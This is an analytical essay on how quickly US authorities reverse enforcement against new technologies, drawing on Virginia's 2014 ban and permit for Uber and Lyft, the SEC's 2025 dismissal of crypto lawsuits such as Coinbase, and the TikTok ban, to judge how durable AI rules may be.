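# Rapid regulatory reversals for new technologies and what they predict for AI rules

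## What counts as a rapid reversal

A rapid regulatory reversal occurs when a public authority goes from acting against a technology to permitting it within months of the event that set off the change. On 5 June 2014, for example, Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles sent cease-and-desist letters to Uber and Lyft, whose apps match passengers with people driving their own cars, because neither company held the state permit for carrying passengers for hire. On 6 August, 62 days later, the department gave both companies permission to operate, as ARLnow's *Virginia Repeals Ban on Uber and Lyft* (2014) reported. The legislature had not changed the law in the meantime.

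US officials have made similar turns over cryptocurrency, drones and online betting. This pattern matters for artificial intelligence because governments have been adopting AI rules since 2023, and companies deciding how much to spend on compliance would like to know how often such rules are reversed. Past cases can help only if it is clear which ones count as reversals. Counting every relaxation of a rule would make reversals look routine, while counting only formal repeals would exclude Virginia.

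### Authority, enforcement action, permission

The authority is whichever public body has legal power over the activity, such as an agency, attorney general, president or legislature. The original decision and the reversal must both come from that body or someone who controls it. In Virginia, the DMV wrote the letters and later granted the permission, while the governor and the attorney general announced the deal.

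An enforcement action is a fine, lawsuit, cease-and-desist letter or prosecution that applies an existing rule to a particular company or person. A commissioner's hostile speech or a draft rule does not count, because nobody is yet in legal jeopardy. Drivers in Virginia were in legal jeopardy because the DMV threatened them with civil penalties of more than $1,000 per violation, according to RVANews' *Uber, Lyft now able to operate in Virginia* (2014).

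A permission is an official act that lets the company carry on with what the authority had tried to stop. It can be temporary, and it can have conditions. Virginia required criminal background checks on drivers, $1 million of insurance cover from the moment a driver accepted a trip, and records open to audit, and the DMV could revoke the whole arrangement if either company broke the terms. Permission here refers to the official position, whatever happens in the market. Uber and Lyft kept operating through all 62 days of the ban, so their customers may barely have noticed it.

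That leaves the clock. How fast it can run depends on which legal instrument the authority has to undo.

### The instruments and how officials undo them

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Repealing it takes another statute, so a president or an agency cannot repeal it, but a court can strike it down as unconstitutional.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency writes under power delegated by Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The Act's definition of rulemaking includes repeal, so an agency generally has to repeat these steps to repeal a final rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024)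 explains. Courts generally treat postponing a rule's effective date as amending the rule, so a postponement generally requires the same steps. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must also give good reasons for the new policy, address any earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider the people who relied on the old rule.

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can quickly overturn a recent rule by passing a resolution that gets a fast track through the Senate. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same". Donald Trump signed fourteen of these resolutions against Obama-era rules, according to the law review article *Presidential Transitions: The New Rules*. An agency can also move faster by skipping the comment period if it has "good cause", but courts have mostly limited this exception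 to emergencies.

The second Trump administration has relied heavily on that exception, and Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, show what it gains by doing so. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency extended the deadlines for oil and gas sites to meet emission limits, effective immediately and without taking comments first. Environmental groups sued, but the agency then took comments and issued a replacement rule in December, and the court dismissed the challenge to the original rule as moot. Courts that have ruled on a related argument, that an agency may skip the usual steps because the president told it to, have rejected it. However, a later judgment cannot undo the extra time companies had from the first day.

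An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. The president who signed it, or any successor, can revoke it at once. Congress can cancel an order's legal effect if the order rests on power that Congress delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Agencies issue guidance to explain how they read the law or plan to use their powers. Guidance is nearly as easy to drop as an executive order, because the agency can withdraw it without notice and comment unless a particular statute requires more.

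An agency can abandon an enforcement action it brought. If the lawsuit ends "with prejudice", the agency cannot bring the same claim again.

Enforcement discretion is an agency's freedom to choose which breaches to pursue, which lets it stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. Outsiders can do little about this. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that such decisions depend on priorities and resources that the agency knows best, and that inaction generally does not coerce anybody. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020) explains that challengers can overcome the presumption if a statute gives real guidelines on when the agency must act or, possibly, if a policy of non-enforcement is so extreme that it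 amounts to abdication. Even then, a challenger needs standing, the right to bring the case, and the Court has severely limited standing to contest government inaction, according to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025). But the next set of officials can usually resume enforcement whenever they like.

A court ruling stands until a higher court reverses it or a legislature rewrites the statute that the judges interpreted. An agency that loses on procedure can also try again. In 2026 a federal court threw out much of a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals because the department had skipped public comment. The court sent the matter back for another attempt, and the government also appealed.

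### Starting and stopping the clock

Whether a reversal counts as rapid depends on the starting date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 6 June 2023 for operating without registration and announced the dismissal of the case on 27 February 2025 (NYU Law, 2025). The dismissal came about 21 months after the suit, which is not rapid, but 38 days after a new president took office on 20 January 2025.

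The end point is also debatable. Coinbase announced on 21 February that the SEC's staff had agreed in principle to drop the case, subject to a vote of the commissioners (Fortune, 2025). One could also fairly start from the election, since the result made it clear that the agency's leadership would change.

| Start of the clock | To the staff's agreement, announced 21 February 2025 | To the SEC's dismissal, announced 27 February 2025 |
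|---|---|---|
| SEC files the lawsuit, 6 June 2023 | 626 days | 632 days |
| Presidential election, 5 November 2024 | 108 days | 114 days |
| New president takes office, 20 January 2025 | 32 days | 38 days |

Moving the end changes the answer by six days. Moving the start changes it more than sixteenfold.

The long figure measures how long the enforcement action lasted. The short one measures how quickly the authority reversed itself once it had a reason to. The definition uses the second measure, so the count starts at the event that gave the authority that reason. Someone has to choose this event, usually years later and knowing the outcome, and it is easy to choose one that yields a striking number. A sensible rule is to use only events with a public date that did not depend on the reversal, such as an inauguration, a judgment or a letter, and to give the length of the enforcement action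 next to the shorter figure.

Virginia is a fairly clean case because the cease-and-desist letters were both the enforcement action and the trigger for the talks that followed, but its start and end dates are both open to question. Uber and Lyft had already defied DMV warnings and fines that spring, so counting from the first fine would give more than 62 days. The August permission was also only temporary. The governor signed a permanent law after the companies had worked under the temporary agreement "for the better part of a year", according to Lata's *Governor Signs Law Allowing Uber, Lyft to Operate*.

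The cutoff implied by "months" is also imprecise. A reversal that takes eleven months is not different in kind from one that takes thirteen, and it would be silly to base an argument on that gap.

### Things that resemble a reversal

Some restrictions, such as rules with an end date, expire without any official changing position. Some limits on enforcement do too. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, which leaves the rule legally in force. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the spending ban expires at the end of the fiscal period it covers.

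Slow liberalisation by statute also ends in permission, but through ordinary legislation. Virginia had already begun that process by June 2014, when the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it expected the answer to come from a study that legislators had requested. The DMV's study, *Transportation Network Companies in Virginia* (2014), appeared that December and proposed company licences with an initial fee of $70,000. The permanent law followed. The August permission was a rapid reversal made while this slower process was under way.

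A settlement closes a dispute over past conduct and usually leaves the rule in place. The SEC and Coinbase could have settled the registration charges with no penalty and no repayment of profits, according to *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*, a post on the law-firm blog SKrypto. That would have ended the lawsuit and confirmed that the registration rules applied. Virginia's deal had elements of a settlement, since the companies had to pay their old penalties and drop their appeals, but it counts as a reversal because they also got permission for future rides.

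Non-enforcement is harder to separate from a reversal, and TikTok is the most difficult case to classify. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The company challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court on 17 January 2025 (*TikTok Inc. v. Garland*). The ban took effect on 19 January. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days (White House, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*). By then the service had already shut down and come back, apparently on informal assurances from the Trump campaign, according to Brookings. Users saw a national ban begin and end within days, and the company's defeat in court made almost no difference to them.

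The TikTok case was not a rapid reversal in the strict sense. The Justice Department had brought no enforcement action for the president to reverse, and Congress, which had acted against TikTok, never changed its position. The ban remained law. According to the government, the matter ended through an exception in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) describes how a joint venture with majority-American ownership took over the US app in January 2026, while ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the statute's 20 percent line. It also concludes that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices does not cover the restructured app. That conclusion gave a new permission under an old law because the company's ownership had changed.

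Coinbase counts as a rapid reversal, but it is a weaker example than its fame suggests. The SEC (2025) described its February 2025 dismissal of the case as an exercise of discretion that did not rest "on any assessment of the merits". The securities laws had not changed, and SKrypto's lawyers warned that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue on the same theory. The dismissal also did not give Coinbase permission for the future. For that, it had to wait on a task force that the SEC had set up on 21 January to help write a framework for crypto. Coinbase still counts, unlike TikTok, because the SEC dropped its own case with prejudice, so no later commission can refile over what the complaint alleged up to the day of the dismissal. TikTok's service providers had only a promise in an executive order, which the next president could revoke.

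Speed alone is not enough either. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a limit on showerhead water flow about a week after the president told it to, without taking public comments. That was faster than anything in Virginia. But showerheads are not a new technology, and nearly all of them already complied with the limit, so the repeal let almost nobody do anything new.

These choices affect what the cases seem to show. If TikTok is included, a change of president looks overwhelmingly important and the courts look irrelevant. Both conclusions are less certain without it.

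### Four proposed causes

There are four proposed explanations for rapid reversals. The first is political turnover, in which new officials take control of a regulator and drop what their predecessors started. The second is lobbying and user pressure, in which a company and its customers put more pressure on officials over a ban than they are willing to bear. Third, a court can force a reversal by ruling that the authority lacked the legal power to act. Fourth, where authority is divided, one public body can permit what another is trying to stop, which lets the company keep operating during the dispute.

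## A change of officials and the end of the crypto lawsuits

Political turnover is the simplest of the four explanations. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A regulator has wide discretion over whether to enforce a rule against a particular company.
2. Appointed officials, rather than career staff, exercise that discretion when a case is important.
3. Elections change the appointees.

If all of these hold, an election can end an enforcement campaign within weeks, without any change in the law. US crypto policy is the best test because the SEC both brought the lawsuits and dropped them, and its leadership changed on a known date in between.

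### When a token is a security

A crypto token is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Bitcoin is the best known, but anyone can create a token and sell it to raise money. The SEC can regulate a token only if it is a security or is sold as part of one. Companies that sell securities to the public must usually register the sale and publish information about their business, and platforms where people trade securities must register too.

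The Securities Act of 1933 lists the things that count as securities. Most tokens look nothing like the stocks and bonds on that list, but it also includes "investment contracts", which Congress did not define. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people with no farming experience, and offered them a contract under which an affiliated company would tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that the whole arrangement was a security, although land alone is not. Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

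The test fits a start-up that sells tokens to pay for software it promises to build, since buyers hope the finished software will push up the price. It fits bitcoin badly because no company runs it. Resale is harder to judge because someone who buys a token from a stranger on an exchange has paid its issuer nothing and may hold no promise from it. Coinbase argued that such a sale could not be an investment contract, and almost all of its trading business depended on being right. The SEC replied that the buyer was still relying on the issuer's public promises.

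### The lawsuits

Gary Gensler, whom Joe Biden chose to chair the SEC in 2021, thought that most tokens were securities and that the platforms trading them should register. He saw no need for special rules. Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write some in July 2022. The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on 5 June 2023 and Coinbase, the largest in the United States, the next day. It refused Coinbase's petition that December. The Coinbase complaint named thirteen tokens as securities, and if even one of them was, Coinbase had been running an unregistered exchange.

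On 27 March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied most of Coinbase's request to end the case early. She ruled that the SEC had plausibly alleged that Coinbase was acting as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency (the body that settles trades). She also let the claim about staking proceed. Staking is a service in which customers lock up tokens to help run a blockchain and earn a reward. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that Coinbase had broken the law. Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift* accurately describes the ruling as granting Coinbase's motion in part, but the only claim she dismissed was that Coinbase's separate wallet app made it a broker.

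On 7 January 2025, Judge Failla gave Coinbase permission to ask the appeals court to review her reading of Howey before any trial. Judges allow this only when a legal question could decide the case and there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer. So, thirteen days before the change of president, the SEC had a strong position in the trial court but a real risk of losing on appeal.

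### The officials

The SEC's campaign was unusually easy to reverse because it consisted of lawsuits that applied a 1946 test to new facts. Gensler's successors could end the policy by ending the cases, whereas they would have needed notice and comment to repeal a crypto registration rule if his SEC had adopted one.

Five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms and vote on whether to file or drop a lawsuit. No more than three may belong to one party, and the president picks the chair.

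Winning a presidential election does not automatically give a party a majority on the SEC. Gensler's term ran until June 2026, and Jaime Lizárraga, another Democrat, had a term until 2027. If both had stayed, Democrats would have kept a three-to-two majority. A new chair could still have changed the agency's priorities, but he could not have counted on the votes to dismiss the Coinbase case. Both resigned by the inauguration, leaving two Republicans, Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, and one Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw. Chairs normally resign when the other party wins the White House, but this is a custom, not a legal requirement. Staying might only have delayed the change, since in March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission well before their terms ended.

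The SEC moved quickly once its majority had changed. On 21 January it announced that Trump had made Uyeda acting chairman, according to Winston & Strawn's *Mark T. Uyeda Named Acting Chairman of the SEC* (2025). The same day, Uyeda put Peirce in charge of the new Crypto Task Force, according to the SEC (2025). When the SEC dismissed the Coinbase case on 27 February, it cited the task force's pending work rather than the merits. The Senate had not yet confirmed Paul Atkins, Trump's choice for permanent chair. Coinbase's chief executive said in a statement that the company had paid no fine and changed nothing about its business, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

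Coinbase was the first of several. In late February the SEC also closed investigations of the trading app Robinhood's crypto business, the digital-art marketplace OpenSea and Uniswap Labs, which develops software for trading tokens without a central exchange. It then dropped most of its large registration lawsuits, whatever stage they had reached:

| Company | SEC sued | State of the case in January 2025 | What the SEC did in 2025 |
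|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase (exchange) | June 2023 | Most claims intact, early appeal allowed | Dismissed it in February |
| Kraken (exchange) | November 2023 | Judge had refused to dismiss it | Dismissed it in March |
| Consensys (maker of the MetaMask wallet) | June 2024 | No ruling on the merits | Dismissed it in March |
| Cumberland DRW (trading firm) | October 2024 | Barely begun | Dismissed it in March |
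| Binance (exchange) | June 2023 | Most claims intact | Asked for a pause in February, dismissed it in May |
| Ripple (company behind the XRP token) | December 2020 | Final judgment, both sides appealing | Dropped its appeal in August; the penalty stands |

The SEC dropped a case that was a few months old along with ones that had survived a judge's scrutiny. If it had been reacting to the strength of its evidence, it would probably have kept some of them. It stopped trying to make the industry register, but it still brought some fraud cases, including one against the token company Unicoin in May 2025. The claim that crypto enforcement had stopped by December, from a New York Times analysis summarised in Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *Block & Order Weekly Docket (December 15, 2025)* (2025), is therefore slightly too strong.

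The Justice Department made a similar change in April 2025, when it disbanded its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team and told prosecutors to stop pursuing platforms for what their users did. The department and the SEC had different cases and judges and enforced different laws, but a new president had picked the leaders of both.

### Ripple and the limits of turnover

However, the second Trump administration ended a line of cases that the first one had started. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, in the last days of Trump appointee Jay Clayton's time as chair. Biden's appointees continued the case for four years, so the 2021 change of officials produced no reversal, even though a Democratic administration had replaced a Republican one.

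So a change of officials changes policy only if the new officials want a different one, and you can't predict the direction of the change from the party or the president. Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but in July 2024 he told a bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would fire Gensler on his first day in office. Turnover cannot explain why he changed his mind. The two obvious candidates for a deeper cause are the SEC's losses to the industry in court and the industry's money.

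### Had the courts already beaten the SEC?

The SEC had lost some important rulings. On 13 July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions but not when it sold XRP to the public through exchanges, since those buyers could not know whose tokens they were getting. Her reasoning was close to Coinbase's argument about resale. The ruling did not bind other judges, and within weeks Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected the distinction in another case.

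The SEC's next loss was worse. Grayscale, an investment company, wanted to turn its bitcoin trust into a fund that traded on a stock exchange. The SEC refused, citing the risk of market manipulation, although it had already approved funds based on bitcoin futures, whose price depends on the same market. On 29 August 2023 a federal appeals court called this inconsistent treatment arbitrary and threw out the refusal. On 10 January 2024, 134 days later, the SEC approved a batch of bitcoin funds, including Grayscale's. Gensler voted with the two Republican commissioners against his fellow Democrats.

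Refusing an application is not an enforcement action, so the bitcoin funds fall outside the definition of a rapid reversal. They are still good evidence that a court can make a regulator change its position within months, without an election. But the Grayscale ruling left Gensler very little choice, because to refuse again he would have had to find a new reason and defend it before the same court.

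No comparable ruling forced the SEC to back down on registration. After losing half of the Ripple case, it continued to sue crypto companies. It sued Consensys in June 2024. In October it filed an appeal in Ripple and, 26 days before the election, sued Cumberland DRW. The same officials who gave way after Grayscale kept fighting over registration for as long as they had the power to, which is fairly strong evidence that the courts had not ended the SEC's campaign.

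The courts do help explain why the SEC could retreat so easily. Failla's order let Uyeda's SEC present dismissal as a sensible pause in an unsettled area. A week before the inauguration, another appeals court had ordered the agency to explain more fully why it had refused to write crypto rules. Abandoning a case it had already won would have been more awkward for the agency.

The SEC's new officials could stop pursuing the Ripple case, but they could not undo the judgment their predecessors had won. In August 2024, Judge Torres had imposed a $125 million penalty on Ripple and ordered it to obey the registration rules in future. In 2025, the SEC and Ripple jointly asked her to lift the order and cut the penalty to $50 million. She refused, both sides dropped their appeals that August, and her judgment stood.

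### The money

The industry's political spending is the more serious rival explanation. Most of it went through Fairshake, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of Fairshake's money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Coinbase and Ripple, both defendants in SEC lawsuits. Fairshake and its affiliates spent well over $100 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of that went on the successful campaign to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Mr. Bitcoin Goes to Washington* concluded that the industry had "helped engineer its own remarkable reversal of fortune". AI investors have since funded super PACs on the same model.

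There are reasons to doubt that Fairshake caused this. It stayed out of the presidential race, but the president chose the SEC's chair, and Congress cannot dismiss an SEC lawsuit. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by about eleven points, and he ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate. He could easily have lost even if no crypto money had been spent against him.

The 2026 midterms roughly repeated the experiment. Brown ran for the Senate again and won decisively, although crypto committees spent more than $60 million against him, as Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. They put the industry's total spending at about $200 million. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, takes her lower figure from an independent tracker and says that the committees came up "nearly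 dry". Lang and Price note that the industry nonetheless won most of the races it entered. Both can be true, because a committee can always raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The expensive, close races are the informative ones. Brown lost in Ohio in 2024 and won there in 2026, when the industry spent more, so the national mood seems to have mattered more than the money.

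Still, this only shows that money doesn't reliably win elections. The money may have persuaded candidates that the crypto industry was worth courting. Trump changed his position on crypto while the industry's executives were raising money for him, and a few months before his family launched its own crypto business, World Liberty Financial. Outsiders can't know which of these mattered to him. But if a candidate adopts an industry's position during a campaign and carries it out in office, then lobbying and the change of officials are parts of the same cause.

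### Without the election

The lawsuits might have ended anyway. Democrats had begun to split over crypto. In May 2024 the House passed a bill that would have moved much of the SEC's authority over crypto to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of derivatives markets, and 71 Democrats voted for it. The same month the Senate voted 60 to 38 to cancel SEC guidance that discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, voted for the measure, and Biden had to veto it to save the guidance. A week after the Senate's vote, the SEC cleared the way for funds that hold ether, the second-largest token, though most observers had expected it to refuse. During her campaign, Kamala Harris talked about encouraging digital assets, and she might well have replaced Gensler with someone milder.

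The Coinbase appeal was also pending, though the appeals court had not yet agreed to hear it. A ruling for Coinbase would have defeated the SEC's theory about resale in New York, but it would probably have taken a year or more and would not have bound the judges hearing the Kraken case in California or the Binance case in Washington.

If Harris had won, her administration would probably have narrowed the campaign of crypto lawsuits over two or three years, through a new law or through settlements, in which companies generally pay something. The SEC would very likely not have dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025 without a payment. The election therefore explains most of the speed and completeness of the reversal, but less of the shift toward a softer policy.

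### How firm the permission is

If new officials can drop a policy in 38 days, their successors can presumably do much the same to its replacement. How easily they can do so depends on which legal instrument grants the permission.

The dismissals bind only the SEC. In April 2025 Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state law for selling unregistered securities, on much the same theory that the SEC had just abandoned.

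On 17 March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC jointly published interpretive guidance that sorts tokens into five categories: digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, payment stablecoins and digital securities. Only digital securities remain under the securities laws, and bitcoin, ether and XRP are not among them (Holland & Knight, 2026). A token outside that category can still become "subject to" an investment contract if its issuer makes certain promises to buyers. This is a version of the orange-grove reasoning, which treats the deal, not the land, as the security. The guidance gives the industry most of what Coinbase had argued for in court. But a later commission could withdraw it without taking comments, and judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow it.

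An agency rule would be harder to reverse. On 18 August 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed "Regulation Crypto Assets", a set of rules for selling tokens that come with an investment contract. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) warned clients not to rely on the proposal yet, since it has no effect until the commissioners vote to adopt it. Adoption would also give companies stronger legal protection than guidance does. Under the Securities Act, anyone who follows an SEC rule in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the agency later rescinds the rule or a court strikes it down.

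A statute protects only one part of crypto policy. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, covers stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and it says that stablecoins issued under it are not securities. The bill had failed its first procedural vote in the Senate, 48 to 49, when Democrats objected to the Trump family's crypto interests, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Forty days later it passed 68 to 30, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery. But regulators had to write many of the detailed rules, and they were still writing them a year after the signing, according to *Senate Negotiates Clarity Act, GENIUS Act Implementation Continues* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026).

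The Clarity Act was meant to do the same for the rest of the market by setting out in law which tokens the SEC regulates and which the CFTC regulates, and by giving the CFTC power over ordinary trading in tokens. The CFTC can currently police fraud in that trading but cannot set general rules for exchanges. The House passed the bill in July 2025. In the Senate it stalled for months over interest-like rewards on stablecoins, which banks opposed, and over ethics provisions for officials with crypto holdings, according to the law firm Steptoe. An ethics amendment had already failed on party lines in committee in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

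On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, a step that required 60 votes. Before the vote, Stablecoin Insider estimated that perhaps two Democrats would join the 53 Republicans, which would still have left the bill about five votes short.

The stablecoin bill shows that a bill can recover from a lost vote, but the CLARITY Act has less time to do so. Democrats did well in the November midterms, and a bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. In mid-November Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main Republican supporters, was still arguing that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Meanwhile, some Democrats were discussing a different bill that would give the SEC more power, according to *Democrats discuss new crypto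 law with more power for SEC* (Radar Digital, 2026). Radar Digital is a small outlet, so its report is best taken as a sign of mood.

The agencies have gone ahead without Congress. Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026) noted in August that the CFTC planned to advance crypto rules whether or not the bill passed. In early December Atkins said that SEC staff should start work in the coming months on formal rules for tokenized securities, which are ordinary securities recorded on a blockchain. These rules would go beyond an exemption the agency created in September, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). The crypto news site Coin360 explains that the industry has generally preferred legislation because a later administration can more easily reverse what agencies do. It makes sense for Atkins to want formal rules now, since a rule that has been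 through notice and comment is the closest an agency can come to legislation.

The midterms do not put this at immediate risk, because a new Congress can hold hearings and cut budgets but does not appoint commissioners. Crenshaw's departure, which Paul Hastings reported at the turn of 2026, left the SEC with no Democratic members. The 2028 presidential election is the first that could give the agency hostile leadership, and the new president would take office on 20 January 2029. An SEC chair appointed then could withdraw the March 2026 interpretation almost at once and resume filing lawsuits. The general time limit on SEC penalties is five years, so those suits could seek penalties for conduct as far back as early 2024, except where a dismissal, a rule or the GENIUS Act prevented it.

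## Companies, customers and lobbying in ridesharing

Virginia had the same officials when it banned Uber and Lyft as when it permitted them. Governor Terry McAuliffe and Attorney General Mark Herring had taken office in January 2014, and the same DMV commissioner, Richard Holcomb, sent the cease-and-desist letters in June and the permits in August. No court had ruled on the ban. Eight taxi companies had sued to shut the services down, and a law professor at the University of Virginia expected them to get their injunction. With new officials and a court ruling excluded, the remaining explanation is pressure from the companies and their customers, unless the officials had never much wanted a ban.

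### Operating first and changing the law later

The law professors Barry and Pollman named the companies' strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016). A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business whose success depends on changing the law, and plans from the beginning to change it. Most corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal, as when carmakers fight emissions limits.

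A ridesharing company enters a market without asking permission, claiming that the old rules never contemplated a business like its own, which is often at least arguable. Then it grows as fast as it can, because a popular service is harder to ban. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it lowered fares by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. When a regulator finally acts, the company asks its customers to complain and also hires ordinary lobbyists. It can win without a new statute, because a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old one is just as good for business.

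New York shows how the customer part works. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of services like Uber. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. (The city did cap the number of cars in August 2018.)

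The strategy suits only some businesses. Barry and Pollman think the company must be able to add customers quickly and cheaply, reach them directly and often, and know where they live, so that each complaint goes to the right legislator. The customers must also care enough to act. It helps if many of them are well off, because American policy changes more often when high earners want it to. It also helps if some people on the app are struggling, because advertisements featuring them win more sympathy.

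Defying a law and rallying customers to change it works only against some kinds of law. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but executives tend not to risk prison. In some states running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony, and payment companies have been more careful than Uber. State and local rules are easier targets than national ones because a company can choose where to fight and can survive a few defeats. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened in the surrounding towns and waited. The strategy also needs politicians to be the ones deciding, since judges with long terms have little reason to respond to mass emails from customers.

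Barry and Pollman drew this list mostly from companies that had won, so a selection effect is likely, because many other companies may have met the conditions and failed. They do mention some defeats, such as a 2015 marijuana initiative in Ohio that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow the crop for recreational use. The backers spent over $20 million and lost. Still, the list implies predictions that can be tested on other cases, including that the strategy should do badly wherever courts or a national authority make the decision.

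### Two sets of rules

Barry and Pollman describe what a company does, while *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes what happens to the rules. It examines Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and finds a two-step pattern it calls "disruptive regulation". First, the new company ignores the existing rules and gets away with it, though the rules stay on the books. Then officials write separate rules for the newcomer, so taxis and ridesharing cars do much the same job under different laws.

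Collier, Dubal and Carter found "challenger capture" in ridesharing, in which the newcomer mostly got the rules it wanted. In the classic theory of regulatory capture, an established industry controls its regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. They also stress that customers and drivers had no organisation of their own. Uber acted as their surrogate and decided when they should complain and about what.

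This often led cities to back down quickly. Seattle's council voted in March 2014 to limit each company to 150 drivers on the road at once. The companies backed a petition for a referendum, which suspended the law in April, and by July the council had passed a new law without the cap.

State legislatures were even friendlier to Uber. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, cites Collier, Dubal and Carter's finding that most state bills on Uber won more than 70 percent support from both parties. Legislators in the vast majority of states also overrode local rules, according to *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by NELP and the Partnership for Working Families. Both groups campaign for workers and the report is openly hostile to Uber, but its claim is easy to check against the laws. The Code of Virginia, for example, gives the DMV exclusive control of ridesharing and does not authorise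 local ordinances.

Drivers gained less from the alliance with Uber than passengers did. Lawyers went to court to win drivers the rights of employees but had not succeeded by 2018. California's legislature sided with the drivers in 2019, but the ridesharing and delivery companies spent roughly $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, which voters approved in November 2020.

### How Virginia changed its mind

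Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had evidence of Uber and Lyft drivers in northern Virginia by autumn 2013. In January 2014, two legislators introduced bills to accommodate such services. They agreed to wait a year while the DMV studied the question, according to the agency.

Lyft launched in Norfolk after the DMV had refused it temporary authority to operate, according to *Hampton Roads gets a Lyft; defiant company gets fine* (Forster, 2014), which describes correspondence the agency had released. On 2 April a Lyft manager suggested that the DMV could grant this authority until the legislature acted. A DMV official refused the next day because the law reserved it for an "immediate and urgent need" that existing carriers could not meet, and she saw no such need and no shortage of carriers. Lyft launched on 25 April with a party at a pub and coupons for free rides. The following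 Monday the DMV fined Lyft $9,000 for eight earlier trips, and it fined Uber $26,000 the same month. Both companies appealed and kept operating.

The cease-and-desist letters went out on Thursday 5 June. The next day Uber emailed its Virginia customers under the subject line "You have the right to ride", according to The Daily Signal. It also gave them Holcomb's email address and phone number. Hundreds wrote to him, and he spent the weekend replying.

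Within 48 hours of the letters, Virginia's transportation secretary, Aubrey Layne, told the DMV not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Uber's lobbyists had just agreed to meet the governor's aides. These details come from internal documents obtained by the Washington Post, whose article the Daily Herald reprinted as *Uber's aggressive lobbying of state, local officials pays off*. About two weeks after the letters, Layne told Uber's lobbyists that the administration wanted the company "to be able to operate legally in Virginia". A week later, one of the lobbyists sent a state official a draft of the temporary permit, several days before Uber formally applied for it. Holcomb said it "would be a stretch" to say that Uber had written the permit.

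In April the DMV had said Lyft failed the test, but on 6 August it found that both companies met it. Holcomb approved the applications "in view of the strong public support" for the services, according to Government Technology's *Virginia Reaches Agreement With Lyft, Uber*. He added that many customers would not otherwise have hired a car, which addressed whether the services were needed. The permits ran for 180 days, and the DMV could renew them once. McAuliffe signed the permanent law on 17 February 2015.

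Virginia therefore held out for less time than the 62 days between the letters and the permits suggest. The reversal still dates from August, because Layne's instruction was only enforcement discretion and did not give permission to operate, but the drivers' legal risk had practically ended within two days.

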